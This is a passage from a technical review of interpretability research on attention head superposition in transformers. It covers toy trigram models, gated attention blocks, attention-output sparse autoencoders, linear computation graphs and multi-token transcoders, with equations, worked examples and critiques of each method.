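The two-head solution contains only two computations, one in each head: a lookup table for the current token and a conditional correction. This undermines the original argument for superposition, which was that the heads seemed to need to implement more computations than there were heads, because there were more trigrams than heads. The lookup doesn't need attention. In an ordinary transformer, the direct path from the embedding to the output could store it, and then a single head for the correction might be enough.

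Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description of their example. They also noted that trained models don't usually separate the two jobs so cleanly, and that the heads instead divide the trigrams between them. Distributed computation is therefore still a fair description of what such models learn, but the number of trigrams is a poor measure of how many computations they contain.

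### When the answer depends on two source tokens

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, looked for a different reason for heads to share a computation. They had originally planned to study combinations of the name movers in GPT-2 small, but found that task simple enough to suggest a single feature, though it was complicated enough that it could involve several. In their toy task, the destination token is always a 0 at the end of the sequence, and the answer depends on two source tokens. The source tokens are numbers from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and they appear among irrelevant tokens from 5 to 11. Each of the ten possible pairs has its own answer, regardless of order.

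A one-layer model with two five-dimensional heads solved this perfectly. Each head has a ranking of the four tokens and attends almost entirely to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking is the reverse of the other's. In the model that Greenspan and Wynroe describe, the rankings are 2, 3, 4, 1 for the first head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the second. When two different tokens appear, each head therefore attends to a different one.

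Because of the rankings, the token a head attends to also indicates that certain other tokens are absent. Suppose the sequence contains a 3 and a 4. The first head attends to the 3, which it would not do if there were a 2, so it raises only the answers for 3 with 1, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4. The second head attends to the 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the answers for 4 with 2, 4 with 3 and 4 with 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise, so it scores highest.

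This is a clear case of a shared computation, since neither head alone can identify the answer for 3 and 4. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because Greenspan and Wynroe also found that a single head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions. Such a head could, for example, split its attention equally between the two tokens. Suppose each token adds 1.5 to the score of the answer for its own repetition and 1 to the score of the answer for each of its other three pairs, before weighting by attention. Then, for a 3 and a 4, the correct answer scores 1, the answers for the two repetitions score 0.75 each, and the remaining candidates score at most 0.5. For two 3s, the correct answer scores 1.5 and the others at most 1.

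The two-head models nevertheless learned the opposed rankings far more often than any other scheme. They also reached perfect accuracy with only one dimension per head, although solutions with fewer than three dimensions per head sometimes split attention between tokens and were much harder to understand. So training can spread a computation over two heads even when one slightly larger head would be enough, and finding such a computation doesn't prove that the layer had too few heads.

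### Five units mixed into two heads

In January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly at Anthropic took a more direct approach by fixing the number of units in advance, rather than choosing a task and counting its patterns. They generated OV circuits for five ideal heads and, for each sample, drew random residual vectors and a random attention pattern for each head. The patterns and OV circuits were very sparse. The target was the summed output of the five heads after a ReLU.

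The model had to imitate this with two heads. It received the five true patterns $A^1, \dots, A^5$ and learned a matrix $M$ that mixed them into two, and it used the same matrix to mix the OV circuits:

$$\tilde{A}^j = \sum_i M_{ji} A^i, \qquad \tilde{W}^j = \sum_i M_{ji} W_{OV}^i$$

Writing $m_i$ for the column of $M$ that belongs to unit $i$, a point in the plane, the output before the ReLU becomes

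$$\sum_j \sum_s \tilde{A}^j_{t,s}\, \tilde{W}^j x_s = \sum_{i,k} (m_i \cdot m_k) \sum_s A^i_{t,s}\, W_{OV}^k\, x_s$$

The model should produce the terms with $i = k$. In the others, one unit's pattern moves another unit's information. Five non-zero vectors in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so a model that keeps all five units has some of this interference. If the five points lay evenly on a circle of radius 1, the factor would be 1 for each unit with itself, about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. Sparse patterns and OV circuits make most of the unwanted terms zero on any given input, and the ReLU can remove any negative interference that remains.

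Jermyn, Olah and Conerly plotted the five columns and found that their geometry strongly resembled that of earlier toy models of superposition, in which features often form regular shapes. With dense OV circuits, the signs of superposition mostly disappeared. He et al. cite the experiment as a direct demonstration of attention superposition, and Jermyn et al. later gave it as part of the reason their team made the subject a priority.

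This experiment avoids the counting problem of the trigram tasks because the data do come from five separate units. But its model isn't a working attention layer. It has no queries, keys or softmax, and it gets the correct patterns as an input. The result therefore supports the idea that several sparse units can fit into fewer heads with tolerable interference, but it doesn't show whether a transformer that has to compute its own patterns would learn to do this.

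Two later studies are relevant to that question. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained three heads on two regression tasks and found that each head contributed to both, with one head positive for the second task and negative for the first. With four heads, each task could have had its own positive and negative head. Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether one compares the three heads with those four roles or with the two tasks.

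*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives preliminary evidence from a small transformer whose second layer uses eight heads of eight dimensions each to learn skip trigrams for 12,800 classes. When only one of these heads was active, sharpening its attention improved its performance. But interactions between sharpened heads often made the whole network perform worse. This could happen if the heads partly cancel each other's apparent errors, although other interactions between them could have the same effect.

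### How a gated attention block works

If the heads in a layer share computations, one remedy is to train a larger layer that does the same job without sharing. In *Gated Attention Blocks* (2024), Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey tried this for OV-incoherent trigrams. They treat heads that share a trigram as an AND gate, in which several heads must attend to the same source from the same destination and the output disappears if one is missing. Their block penalizes having more than one head active on such a pair.

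The new block has twice as many heads as the original, each with its own query, key, value and output weights. Each head also has two extra sets of weights that turn a residual vector into a gate. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey use gates with one dimension, so every position gets one number as a destination and one as a source:

$$q^h_t = w_{QG}^h \cdot x_t + b_{QG}^h, \qquad k^h_s = w_{KG}^h \cdot x_s + b_{KG}^h$$

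The block multiplies the two numbers and clamps the product, which means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

$$g^h_{t,s} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; q^h_t\, k^h_s)\big)$$

The result is a mask that the block lays over the head's ordinary attention pattern. The output at position $t$ is

$$\sum_h \sum_{s \le t} g^h_{t,s}\, A^h_{t,s}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_s$$

These gates take a separate value for every pair of positions, unlike the gates in causal head gating. In the three-output example, a new head for Z could have a destination number of 1 at destination 3 and 0 at the other two, and a source number of 1 at A. Its gate would then open only between destination 3 and A, and the head could write Z by itself. The masked weights no longer have to sum to one, so a head with closed gates contributes nothing.

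Training has two goals. The block should reproduce the original layer's output from the same input, and for each pair of positions, few gates should be open. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{0.6}$$

where the first term is the mean squared error and the second applies the following penalty across the heads at each pair of positions:

$$\Big(\sum_h \big(g^h_{t,s}\big)^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

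The exponent of 0.6 discourages sharing between heads. One gate at 1 gives a penalty of 1, two gates at 0.5 give about 1.59, and two gates at 1 give about 3.17, whereas a plain sum would give the first two cases the same penalty. Passing information between two positions therefore incurs the smallest penalty when only one head does it. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey also normalise the value and output weights during training. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every gate and compensating with larger weights.

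They also tried gates that could only be 0 or 1, but these made training too unstable. Starting from copies of the original heads with some noise added should have kept the new block closer to the old one, but starting from random weights removed the sharing more reliably, so they did that for the main results.

### Four heads and five trigrams

The main experiment uses a one-layer model with four heads and five trigrams that all begin with the token 0:

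| Source | Destination | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |

The data consisted of 100,000 random prompts of 11 tokens. To find out where the model stored each trigram, Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey set the outputs of different combinations of heads to zero. They counted a trigram as stored in a head if the model still ranked the correct next token first no matter which of the other heads they zeroed. By this test, the original model stored four of the trigrams in single heads and spread the trigram ending in 9 over all four heads.

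A gated block with eight heads was then trained on the original layer's outputs, with $\alpha = 0.3$. In the trained block, each of the five trigrams was handled by a single head. The first head alone was enough for the trigram that the original model had spread over four heads, and removing one or several of the other seven no longer changed the prediction.

The method also worked on models with two heads and three trigrams and with three heads and four trigrams. In the trained models, the sharing didn't follow the scheme in the table above, since heads did not always attend fully to the source. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey didn't investigate the exact mechanism, but they also built models with hand-set weights that follow the scheme exactly, including one that fits three trigrams into two heads with one dimension each. The gated block also separated the trigrams in these models.

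### Why the success is hard to interpret

The new block has eight heads for five trigrams, enough to give each trigram its own head. An ordinary attention layer with eight heads might have done the same without gates. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare their block with such a layer, or with a gated block trained without the penalty. They report that their choices helped while they were tuning the method, but without these controls it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gates and how much from the extra heads.

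Another gap in the ablation test is that, as described, it only checks whether the correct token remains the top prediction when the trigram occurs, not what the model predicts when the source token is missing. A layer could therefore pass even though two heads compute its trigrams together, as in the lookup-and-correct algorithm from July 2023. On prompts that contain a 0, the correcting head writes nothing, so removing it changes nothing and the lookup head would count as encoding every trigram by itself. But without the correcting head, the model would predict 4 after every 1, whether or not a 0 had appeared.

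A larger problem is that the block is a new network, trained from random weights only to match the old layer's outputs. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey did not check in depth whether it works the same way inside. The block shows that a layer can produce these outputs with one head per trigram, but not how the original four heads produced them, and it gives no head loadings to link the new heads to the old ones. Mathwin et al. suggest a variant that would copy and freeze the original weights and train only the gates. This would stay closer to the original layer and might separate the different functions of a polysemantic head, but they expect it would not remove superposition.

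Applying the method to a language model would raise further difficulties. The toy models have one layer, one-hot embeddings that keep every token separate, no layer normalisation and no information about position. Without that information, they can't contain a previous-token head. Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey expect that behaviours such as attending to the previous token will need gates with more than one dimension.

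The penalty also needs tuning. If it is too strong, the block learns none of the trigrams, and if it is too weak, the heads continue to share trigrams. The values that worked for the three trained models were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In a toy model, a researcher can choose the value by checking which one recovers the known trigrams. A language model has no list of known trigrams to check against, so a wrong setting would be harder to notice. Many of the gated heads encoded none of the five trigrams. They might be idle, or they might help match the original output in a way the test didn't measure.

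### Heads that read different tokens

Even a well-tuned penalty would miss some shared computations, because it compares heads only when they connect the same destination to the same source. In Greenspan and Wynroe's model, a sequence with a 3 and a 4 makes one head attend from the final 0 to the 3 and the other from that 0 to the 4. If a gated block copied this solution, one gate would be open for each pair of positions, and each would incur a penalty of 1, the minimum for an open gate. The penalty would therefore not push training to separate the two heads, even though they depend on each other for the answer.

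Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a penalty along another dimension of the gates, such as across sources, might help. A commenter on their post agreed that the method removes the kind of sharing it was built to remove, but thought it looked specifically designed for skip trigrams. The commenter also described two cases it would miss besides heads that read different sources.

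If each head and each pair of heads within a layer carries one trigram, two layers of $n$ heads have room for $n^2 + n$ trigrams, or 20 with four heads per layer. A model with more trigrams than that might also combine heads from different layers, which the penalty never compares.

The other case arises when a single head is too small for the information it has to move. Suppose a layer has three heads and three tasks, each of which needs two heads to copy everything from a source. The layer could use heads 1 and 2 for the first task, 2 and 3 for the second, and 3 and 1 for the third. Six heads would allow a separate pair for each task, which would be easier to understand. But both arrangements open two gates per task, so the penalty is the same.

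The authors accepted these points in their reply. They said that variants of the method might still handle other kinds of superposition inside one layer, but that the method could not currently handle sharing across layers.

The last case may be relevant to real models. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the heads that share previous-token behaviour use non-overlapping subspaces in their OV circuits, so they move different information from the same token. The heads in the trigram example instead write to the same outputs and partly cancel each other. A gated block would penalise the language model's heads for attending to the same place, even though their outputs don't interfere.

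## Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to find recurring directions in the combined output of a layer's heads. It leaves the heads unchanged, whereas a gated attention block replaces them with new ones. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained each SAE on all of a layer's heads together, so that one feature could draw on several of them. Most of the features they sampled were interpretable, and at least one clearly relied on more than one head.

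### One dictionary for all the heads

Before the output matrix, each head has a short vector, the weighted average of the values at the positions it attends to:

$$m^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\, W_V^h x_s$$

Kissane and colleagues concatenated these vectors and trained the SAE to reconstruct the result, $m_t$. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, so $m_t$ has 768 dimensions. The activation of feature $i$ is $f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i^\top m_t + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is its encoder weight vector and $b_i$ is its encoder bias. Its decoder direction is $d_i$.

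Training one SAE on the concatenated head outputs, rather than a separate SAE for each head, allows a feature to span several heads. A training penalty on the sum of activations favours such features when heads tend to contribute together. Suppose one head contributes a vector of length 3 whenever another contributes one of length 4. Two separate features would need activations of 3 and 4, which sum to 7, but a joint feature would need an activation of only 5, because the two vectors occupy different coordinates. The penalty favours the joint feature even if the heads do separate jobs that happen to coincide, so a feature that spans several heads is a reason to look for a shared computation but doesn't prove there is one.

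The SAE could also have used the layer's final output. Since that is a linear function of $m_t$, Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features there. But the output matrix adds the heads together, whereas in $m_t$ each head still has its own coordinates. This makes it easy to calculate head loadings from the decoder. Write $d_{i,k}$ for the part of $d_i$ that belongs to head $k$. The loading is

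$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If a feature's parts have length 0.8 in one head, 0.6 in another and zero elsewhere, the loadings are about 0.57 and 0.43.

### Direct feature attribution

The loadings describe a feature in general. To find out which heads activate it on a particular prompt, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution, which applies the arithmetic of direct logit attribution to a feature instead of an output token. The encoder's weights also divide into one block per head, so the dot product inside the ReLU is a sum over heads. Substituting the definition of $m^h_t$ then splits each head's share by source position:

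$$w_i^\top m_t = \sum_h w_{i,h}^\top m^h_t = \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; w_{i,h}^\top W_V^h\, x_s$$

The split is exact for the attention pattern that occurred, apart from the bias, which doesn't belong to any head. But it takes that pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to a token. It also doesn't predict what would happen if the token were different, because changing $x_s$ can change the pattern as well as the value. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves the QK circuits largely unexplained.

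Because contributions are summed over heads, different combinations can also produce the same activation. Suppose a feature has a bias of −2 and two heads contribute to it. Contributions of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 all produce an activation of 1. In the first two cases one head is sufficient, but in the third, removing either head turns the feature off. The activation alone therefore doesn't show whether one head was sufficient or both were necessary. To find out, a researcher has to look at each head's contribution on each prompt.

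### How well the dictionaries fit

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on GELU-2L (a two-layer research model), GPT-2 small, and Gemma-2B (a Google model with about 2 billion parameters).

| Model | Layers | Dictionary size | L0 | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | Second of two | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-2 small | All 12 | 24,576, or 49,152 in layers 5 and 7 | 3 to 21 | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97%, average 80% |
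| Gemma-2B | Layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Loss recovered is the share of the increase in loss from zeroing the activations that the model avoids when it uses the SAE's reconstruction instead. If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.5 with zeros and is 3.1 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 80%. Zero ablation is a harsh baseline, so the percentages may look better than they would with mean ablation. Percentages for a single layer also can't be compared directly with those for the whole residual stream, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss far more.

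For the last column, two of the researchers inspected 30 random features per SAE. They counted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in both its 20 strongest examples and weaker ones. They excluded features that almost never activate. The samples are small, so the estimates are quite uncertain. For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from 41% to 77%. Most features are probably interpretable, but the differences between layers are less certain.

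### One head, hundreds of features

One feature from GELU-2L comes mainly from a single head. It activates when a token that came right before "board" earlier in the text appears again, so it represents the prediction, by induction, that "board" comes next. Over 10 million tokens, head 1.6, an induction head, accounted for 94% of the variance in the heads' contributions. Most of the information came from earlier "board" tokens, and their share rose to more than 99.9% for activations above 5.

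Kissane and colleagues checked that the feature wasn't just a general signal for "board". It stayed inactive in a sentence about fingernails on a "chalk", where "board" was the obvious next word but had no earlier example. It became active when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. When they ablated the feature, 82% of the total increase in loss was on tokens where "board" was the right continuation.

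The same SAE has many similar features. In a simple test, 450 of the 586 features with a loading of at least 0.6 on head 1.6 usually activated on repeats of a token pair but not on its first occurrence. Only 3 of 500 features with little weight on the head did so. Since each feature has only one output direction, the dictionary needs roughly one feature per copied token. Kissane and colleagues warn that families of features like this could require extremely large dictionaries in bigger models.

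### Questions starting with "Which"

Another feature from the same layer does rely on several heads. It activates inside questions that start with "Which" and directly raises the logit of the question mark, so it helps the model keep track of the need for one.

To test this description on ordinary text, Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule that marks the ten tokens after each "Which", stopping early at punctuation. The feature's strong activations matched the rule closely, but its weak activations were more mixed, as they were for the "board" feature. Possible reasons include flaws in the rule, a dictionary that is too small, and interference between features whose directions overlap.

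In direct feature attribution over 10 million tokens, three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance. A head's share is the sum of its squared contributions divided by the same sum for all heads. The three heads all move information mainly from "Which" tokens, and on individual texts several of them attend to those tokens at the same time. This suggests that the heads act together, which can't be inferred from the shares alone because heads that take turns on different texts could produce the same shares. Across all heads, "Which" tokens explained more than half of the variance, and more than 95% when the feature's activation was above 2.

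In one text with two occurrences of "Which", head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. The heads may therefore attend to "Which" for different reasons, or one feature may combine several slightly different signals. The two ways of assigning the feature to heads also give different results for head 1.5, which is important by direct feature attribution but not by decoder loading. These results can differ because the encoder weights determine what activates the feature, while the decoder weights determine what it reconstructs.

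Kissane and colleagues present the feature as a sign that SAEs could help with attention head superposition. The feature is good evidence that several heads can supply the same piece of information, and the SAE found it without anyone specifying which heads to combine. It is much weaker evidence for superposition in the narrow sense, which would require more computations than heads. The heads could be redundant, since the attribution doesn't test what happens when one of them is missing.

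The feature is also active only at destination tokens later in the question, not at "Which", the source of the information. Direct feature attribution can recover the source on any prompt, but only by working backwards through the frozen attention pattern. The SAE has no unit that represents the whole movement from source to destination.

### What features reveal about single heads

Features can also help explain a head that does several jobs. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features with the highest loadings on each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of heads are polysemantic. The top features of head 10.2, for example, included copying digits and completing web addresses. Experiments without SAEs supported the finding that this head does both, since ablating it damaged predictions on each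 task more than ablating any other head in its layer.

The same survey helped distinguish two heads that looked redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but the features of head 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match, such as two repeated tokens instead of one. The researchers took real examples of longer matches and replaced the earlier of the two repeated tokens, leaving a match of one. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

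But the survey is limited by design to features that rely mostly on one head. As Kissane and colleagues point out, it can't detect what a head contributes to a computation shared with other heads, and ten features are too few to show that a head does only one thing.

### A more precise account of the indirect-object circuit

The method's clearest success is on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which the model uses to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than the repeated name, "John". Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they had not determined exactly what the signal contains.

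Kissane and colleagues replaced layer 5's attention output with its SAE features plus the reconstruction error, so that the model still ran normally, then ablated the features one at a time. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated. All three respond to repeated tokens, and which of them matters depends on whether the earlier copy came before or after "and". This suggested that the signal is the name's position relative to "and", rather than its position in the sentence or its distance from the repeat.

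They then tested this without the SAE. In one experiment they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from very different prompts, which had other names and extra text at the start and between the two copies of the name, but kept the name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When the replacement outputs came from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", it retained about 43%. Other substitutes for "and" gave between 29% and 68%. The signal therefore depends heavily on "and" or a similar word, although the variation suggests that some substitutes preserve part of it.

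All three features come mainly from head 5.5, whose attention pattern would look like induction in every case, so describing the head as a whole would have missed the distinction between them. Following the features further also changed the explanation of one S-inhibition head. When the repeated name came after "and", the head helped steer attention away from it, as expected. When the repeated name came before "and", the head helped steer attention towards the other name instead.

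The reconstructions weren't good enough to trace the rest of the circuit. SAEs for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's performance on the task, but those for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 had noticeable errors. In the later layers, the logit difference went up but the model's overall predictions moved away from the original, so the increase didn't indicate a good fit. The errors in late layers may occur because these layers need many features for particular names, each too rare for the SAE to learn well.

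### Connecting features into a linear graph

Explaining a whole circuit also requires linking features across layers. Attention layers are linear when their patterns and normalisation are frozen, so Kissane and colleagues could trace one attention feature back to earlier ones. They had to stop at MLP layers, which remain nonlinear. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, solved this problem in GPT-2 small by replacing each MLP with a transcoder. They also trained SAEs on the attention outputs and decomposed the word embeddings into features.

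In the resulting graph, every active feature is a node. Leaving out biases and reconstruction errors, an attention feature $p$ at position $t$ depends on earlier features $q$ as follows:

$$f_p(t) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{s \le t} \sum_q \Big[\sum_h A^h_{t,s}\; w_p^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_q\Big] f_q(s)\Big)$$

The term in square brackets is the strength of the edge from $q$ to $p$. The model's weights and the dictionaries fix everything in it except the attention pattern. An edge into a transcoder feature from a feature at the same position doesn't involve the attention pattern, so it has the same strength on every input. The strength of an edge through attention carries over to another input only to the extent that the heads attend in the same way on that input.

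To extract a small circuit, Ge and colleagues work backwards from a target, such as a logit, and score each feature by its activation times its gradient. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution, removes low-scoring features during the backward pass instead of afterwards. Suppose a feature contributes only 0.2 to the target because its inputs contribute +5 and −4.8. Ordinary attribution could remove this feature but keep the first input, even though that input affects the target only through the removed feature. Hierarchical Attribution passes no credit back through the removed feature, so it removes the input too. On 20 indirect-object prompts, circuits found this way recovered more of the logit than circuits of the same size found by ordinary attribution.

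The target's activation equals the sum of the scores of the graph's starting nodes, so Ge and colleagues can measure how much of it a circuit accounts for without ablating anything. This avoids confusion from self-repair, but the calculation uses a frozen graph, while in the real model removing a feature could also change where later heads attend. The automatic rule keeps only scores above a positive threshold, so it drops features that suppress the target.

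A smaller circuit, inspected by hand, shows that suppression can matter. A feature in attention layer 1 activates inside square brackets. In text of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an earlier feature for "[" supplied about 104% of the layer 1 feature's activation at "1" and 314% at "3". The figures can exceed 100% because a feature for "]" subtracts from the total. On average, 84% of the positive contribution passed through a single head, 1.1.

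Ge and colleagues also compared two versions of the indirect-object prompt, one with "Mary" first and one with "John" first. The important heads matched those from earlier head-level work, but the features differed between the versions and again depended on which name followed "and". Ge and colleagues describe their interpretation, which covers particular prompts, as non-rigorous. The experiments by Kissane and colleagues considerably strengthen the evidence for the role of "and".

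The graph still treats the attention patterns as fixed. Ge and colleagues explain selected patterns in a separate step, by attributing the scores behind them to pairs of features. The main graph can show what information moved through a head, but explaining why that information came from one token and not another requires the separate step.

### Anthropic's experience with attribution graphs

Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried attention output SAEs in a similar setting, attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a given prompt. The graphs use cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of MLP layers. In the original graphs, an edge between two features sums every possible path through the attention heads in between. The team reports that after adding attention output features, they could locate the attention steps along these paths in particular layers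 and positions, and inspect a feature for each step.

Jermyn and colleagues found this moderately useful, but less so than they had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph, or were easy to guess from them. This is plausible, because the features describe information that attention has moved, and they may add little when the graph already contains that information before and after the move. The graph often still lacks an explanation of why heads attend where they do, which these features don't provide. Jermyn and colleagues give no measurements for their judgement and describe their results as preliminary, so it is better evidence about the practical value of SAEs than about what they can do in principle.

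They also tried a cross-layer version of the attention SAEs. It balanced reconstruction error and L0 better and made the graphs somewhat simpler. They take these results as some evidence that attention outputs contain features spanning several layers.

Jermyn and colleagues came to prefer multi-token transcoders to attention output SAEs for most purposes. Multi-token transcoders give each feature a fixed combination of heads and show its activity at both the source and the destination, whereas the heads behind an attention output feature vary from prompt to prompt. SAEs are still easier to train because they need activations from only one position at a time, while multi-token transcoders must process whole contexts.

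## Multi-token transcoders: features that mix the patterns of several heads

The multi-token transcoder (MTC), which Jermyn and colleagues described in April 2025, models how information moves from a source token to a destination token. Each feature has an activation at each of the two tokens and its own attention pattern connecting them. That pattern is a weighted mix of the patterns of the layer's heads, so one feature can draw on several heads.

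### From source to destination

An MTC takes the residual stream at every position before a layer and predicts either the output of the attention layer alone or the residual stream after the whole layer, including its MLP.

The first step works like an SAE encoder and runs separately at each source position:

$$f_i(s) = \text{ReLU}(w_i^\top x_s + b_i)$$

Next comes the head loading vector, which has one learned number $\ell_{i,h}$ for each head. It is the same on every text. The MTC uses it to combine the patterns that the original heads have just produced:

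$$P^i_{t,s} = \ell_{i,0}\,\delta_{t,s} + \sum_h \ell_{i,h}\, A^h_{t,s}$$

Here $\delta_{t,s}$ is 1 if $t$ and $s$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. This extra "identity" pattern allows a feature to stay where it is, which helps the MTC imitate the residual connection and the MLP. The last step moves the activations along the mixed pattern and decodes them at the destination:

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} P^i_{t,s}\, f_i(s), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \sum_i g_i(t)\, d_i + b$$

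For a small example, suppose head 1 looks mostly at the current token, with weights of 0.1 on the token two back, 0.1 on the previous token and 0.8 on the current one. Head 2 is closer to a previous-token head, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A feature with a loading of 1 on head 1 and −1 on head 2 has the pattern 0, −0.7 and 0.7. If its encoder gives French words an activation of 2 and English words zero, the activation at the current token depends on where the French words are:

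| Two back | Previous | Current | Activation at the current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | French | 1.4 |
| English | French | French | −1.4 + 1.4 = 0 |
| English | French | English | −1.4 |

The feature marks switches into and out of French, which you couldn't guess from either head's pattern. The mix is not a valid attention pattern, because it has a negative entry and its entries sum to zero instead of one.

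However, the loadings describe only where a feature moves. The encoder and decoder learn their own directions and don't use the heads' OV circuits, so a head with a large loading may not write the feature's direction. If two heads attended identically on every text, loadings of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2 would give exactly the same feature.

Training minimises the squared error plus two penalties. One is the usual sparsity penalty on the source activations. The other penalises negative encoder outputs before the ReLU. Without it, a feature whose pre-ReLU output is negative on every input would get no gradient and stay dead. Jermyn and colleagues also save computation by moving only the $k$ features with the largest total activation in a text. Later tokens can then affect earlier ones by changing which features are selected, but $k$ is large enough that late in training fewer than $k$ features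 are active and none are dropped.

### Features in an 18-layer model

Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer, each MTC covering a single layer. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. They don't report what share of the features they could interpret, so it's unclear how typical their examples are.

One feature attends to surprising tokens. In a list of 1s with a few 2s, it attends to the 2s, and in repetitive code it attends to the first place where the pattern breaks. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to negate. Its output is positive up to the reversal and negative afterwards. An MTC feature can change sign at the destination through a negative loading, whereas an ordinary SAE feature can't, because a ReLU never gives a negative activation.

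Features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, as in the French example, were common. Jermyn and colleagues aren't sure what they are for, but suggest they may work like edge detectors in vision, which respond to a change between neighbouring points.

The induction features are the best check on the loadings, because induction heads can be identified without an MTC. These features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of the features often had nearly identical loading vectors. As expected, many features attended only to the current token when the target included the MLP, and far fewer did when the target was the attention output alone. Those few suggest that heads do some work without moving information between tokens.

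### Tying each feature to one head

To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of MTC that keeps only one entry of each head loading vector, so every feature has to use the pattern of a single head. These single-head MTCs usually needed two to four times as many active features as the original MTCs to reach the same error. Their features also looked worse, attending much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the feature's usual pattern.

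This is probably the most direct evidence in the study for computations spread over heads, yet Jermyn and colleagues call it only "a moderate update" towards attention head superposition. They don't explain their reservations, but the comparison could have other explanations.

L0 counts active features regardless of how many heads each one uses, and the training penalties don't discourage a feature from using all of them. Suppose two heads read the same property of a token, and one carries it to the next token while the other carries it to the end of the sentence. If both write along the same direction in a fixed proportion, an ordinary MTC can describe them with one feature. A single-head MTC needs two, so its L0 is twice as high. This difference is not evidence of superposition in the narrow sense, because the two heads are doing two separate jobs.

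A single-head MTC is also a restricted version of an ordinary one, so with ideal training it could never fit better. Only the size of the gap in fit is therefore informative, and some of that gap may come from training, since discrete choices, such as picking one head out of many, are difficult for gradient descent. The drop in interpretability is harder to dismiss, although it is based on the researchers' own inspection of the features.

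What gave the result more weight for Jermyn and colleagues was that MTCs form patterns in the same way as the toy model from January 2024, in which Jermyn, Olah and Conerly made two heads imitate five units. The connection is easy to see if the toy layer's output, before its ReLU, is regrouped by unit:

$$\sum_j \sum_s \tilde{A}^j_{t,s}\, \tilde{W}^j x_s = \sum_k \sum_s \Big(\sum_j M_{jk}\, \tilde{A}^j_{t,s}\Big) W_{OV}^k\, x_s$$

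Each unit's OV circuit now acts on a mix of the two heads' patterns, with weights $M_{1k}$ and $M_{2k}$ that serve as a head loading vector. If real layers stored their units as the toy model does, MTC features, unlike single-head features, would have the right form to represent them. How useful this is depends on how well the toy model matches real layers, and Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, later wrote that it isn't clear whether toy models of this kind capture something that happens in real heads.

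Work from outside Anthropic provides some support. He et al. used units that learn their own queries and keys instead of mixing existing patterns, and found that about 25% of the units were spread over several heads. The two methods therefore give similar evidence, though neither provides the worked example that Luger et al. asked for.

### Learning "where" and "what" together

An MTC jointly learns what a feature represents and how it moves. Alternatively, one can learn features with an SAE first and then find which heads move them. This should work just as well if what a feature represents is independent of how it moves.

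Jermyn and colleagues first compared MTC features by eye with SAE features on the same texts, moving each SAE feature through whichever single head moved it most in that context. Allowing only one head put the SAE features at a disadvantage, but choosing the head separately for each text helped them, because an MTC's loadings are the same for every text. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner, which the team counted as weak evidence that where information moves and what moves are coupled. They had not yet tried moving the SAE features through all the heads, which would have been a fairer comparison.

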